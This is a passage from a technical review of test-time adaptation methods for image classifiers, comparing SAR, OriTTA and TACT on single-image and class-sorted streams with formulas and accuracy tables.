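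SAR's safeguards do not make up for poor batch statistics. Su and colleagues tested SAR on CIFAR-10-C using a network with batch normalisation. With batches of four images, the error was 31.35%, almost the same as with batch estimates alone. With one image, the error was 89.83% for both methods.

### OriTTA: targets from the classifier

In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues published OriTTA, a method for streams that arrive one image at a time. It updates only γ and β, and it moves features towards fixed targets instead of minimising entropy. It derives these targets from the classifier before any test image arrives.

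The final layer computes a score for each class by multiplying the features by that class's weight vector and adding a constant. OriTTA subtracts the average weight vector of all classes from each class's weight vector, which changes every score equally and so doesn't affect predictions. It then scales the result to length 1 to get the class's direction v_c.

Next, the method needs a centre from which to measure these directions. For each class, it starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the network assigns the image to that class. The centre ω is then the point z that minimises

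Σ dist(z, H_c)² + λ · ‖z − z̄‖²

Here H_c is the set of points at which class c has the average score, and z̄ is the mean feature of the artificial images. The first term favours a point where the class scores are as close to equal as possible, and the second keeps that point near realistic features. The weight λ is one hundredth of the number of classes. The target for class c is ω + s · v_c, where s is the median distance of the artificial images from the centre.

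OriTTA adjusts γ and β for a test image only if the image's features lie in a cone around the direction of the predicted class and are among the closest 20% to its target. The adjustment brings the features closer to that direction and limits their distance from the centre. The cone's half-angle is about 74 degrees for the ImageNet ResNet-50 but only 18 degrees for CIFAR-10.

OriTTA also stores one image per predicted class and regularly moves the features of these images towards their targets, so the network does not forget absent classes. Every 200 images, it classifies the stored images again. If more than a quarter of them fall into one class, it restores the original weights.

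The comparison tests seven methods on four networks, with shuffled and class-sorted streams, and with weights that either reset for each corruption or carry over. OriTTA had the highest accuracy in all 16 combinations. The results for the ResNet-50 with group normalisation on shuffled ImageNet-C show the effect of carrying weights over.

| Method | Weights reset for each corruption | Weights carry over |
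|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 40.8% |

EATA and ReCAP also minimise entropy but select or weight the images differently. ReCAP's average accuracy can be misleading, because its accuracy fell below 5% in 33 of 100 runs on foggy images, while OriTTA never collapsed.

On class-sorted ImageNet-C, where each class appeared for 50 images in a row, removing OriTTA's loss that aligns features with class directions lowered accuracy by 13.9 points. Removing its loss on stored images lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10-C, where each class appeared for 1,000 images in a row, removing the loss on stored images lowered accuracy by 8.0 points and raised the number of resets from 0.5 to 37 per run.

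Adding the reset rule alone to SAR raised accuracy from 21.6% to 38.5% on the class-sorted ImageNet-C stream with carried-over weights. About 9,000 times per run, SAR's own rule restored the weights from the start of the current corruption, which were already damaged. The new rule restored the original weights three times.

The comparison leaves out SAR², which has higher published accuracy than OriTTA on single images. SAR² reaches 53.8% against OriTTA's 49.6% with the group normalisation network, and 67.4% against 65.6% with the transformer. The two studies' figures for the older methods are similar, so their tests are probably comparable.

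On CIFAR-10-C, pooling normalisation statistics also seems to work better than OriTTA. The moving average of Su and colleagues reached 75.1% accuracy on single images, apparently with the same network and without updating any weights, while OriTTA reached 73.7% on a shuffled stream with carried-over weights. OriTTA is more likely to have an advantage on class-sorted streams, where a moving average can end up describing the current class instead of the domain. All of OriTTA's tests use artificial corruptions.

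### TACT: removing unstable directions

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACT, a method that assumes alterations such as a change of colour affect only features that should not determine an image's class. TACT computes the features of the image and its altered copies, finds the directions in which they vary most, and removes these directions from both the image's features and the classes' weight vectors.

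Suppose a network uses two features, where the first describes the background and the second describes the object's shape. An image has the values (3, 1). Class A has the weights (1, 0.2) and class B has (0.2, 1), so the scores are 3.2 and 1.6 and the network chooses A. If the copies vary mainly in the first feature, TACT removes it. The scores become 0.2 and 1, and the network chooses B.

The basic method requires no weight updates by gradient. Liu and colleagues tested it on transformers with batches of 64.

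| Dataset | Measure | Unadapted | TACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls (sound recordings) | F1 score, averaged over classes | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Accuracy | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Accuracy in the worst group | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and sketches) | Accuracy | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | Accuracy | 63.0% | 63.3% |

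TACT could run on a batch of one image, because it finds the directions separately for each image, but these experiments do not measure its accuracy in that case. It also needs many copies of each image, with 128 to 512 giving good results, so it replaces a large batch with a large amount of computation.

On Camelyon17, a general set of image alterations gave 79.7%, much better than the colour changes designed for tissue images. Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings based on performance on labelled test data, which a deployed system would not normally have, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

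### Distribution-level estimates in another form

SAR², OriTTA and TACT do without batch means and variances but still keep some estimates from the stream, mostly near the classifier instead of in every normalisation layer.

| Method | Estimate from the stream | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| SAR² | Average features of each predicted class | Moving average |
| OriTTA | Distance that separates the closest 20% of features from the rest, for each class | Small adjustment after each suitable image |
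| TACT | Class weight vectors after removing unstable directions | Plain average over all batches |

These estimates also have sampling error. OriTTA starts each distance limit from the fourth smallest of 20 values. For independent images, the share of features within such a limit averages 19%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A poor limit admits too many or too few images to the weight updates, but unlike a poor batch variance, it does not directly distort every image's features.

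They can also lag behind a change of domain. OriTTA raises a class's limit by 0.4% whenever an image in the cone lies beyond it, so 50 such images in a row raise it by only 22%. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class for each corruption and severity. TACT's plain average gives the hundredth batch a weight of only 1%, so it would adjust even more slowly if the domain changed late in the stream. However, TACT depends less on its average. On Camelyon17, only removing the unstable directions from the image's features gave 69.4%, compared with 70.2% for the full method. The gap was larger on Birdcalls, where this step alone gave 25.9% and the full method 31.1%.
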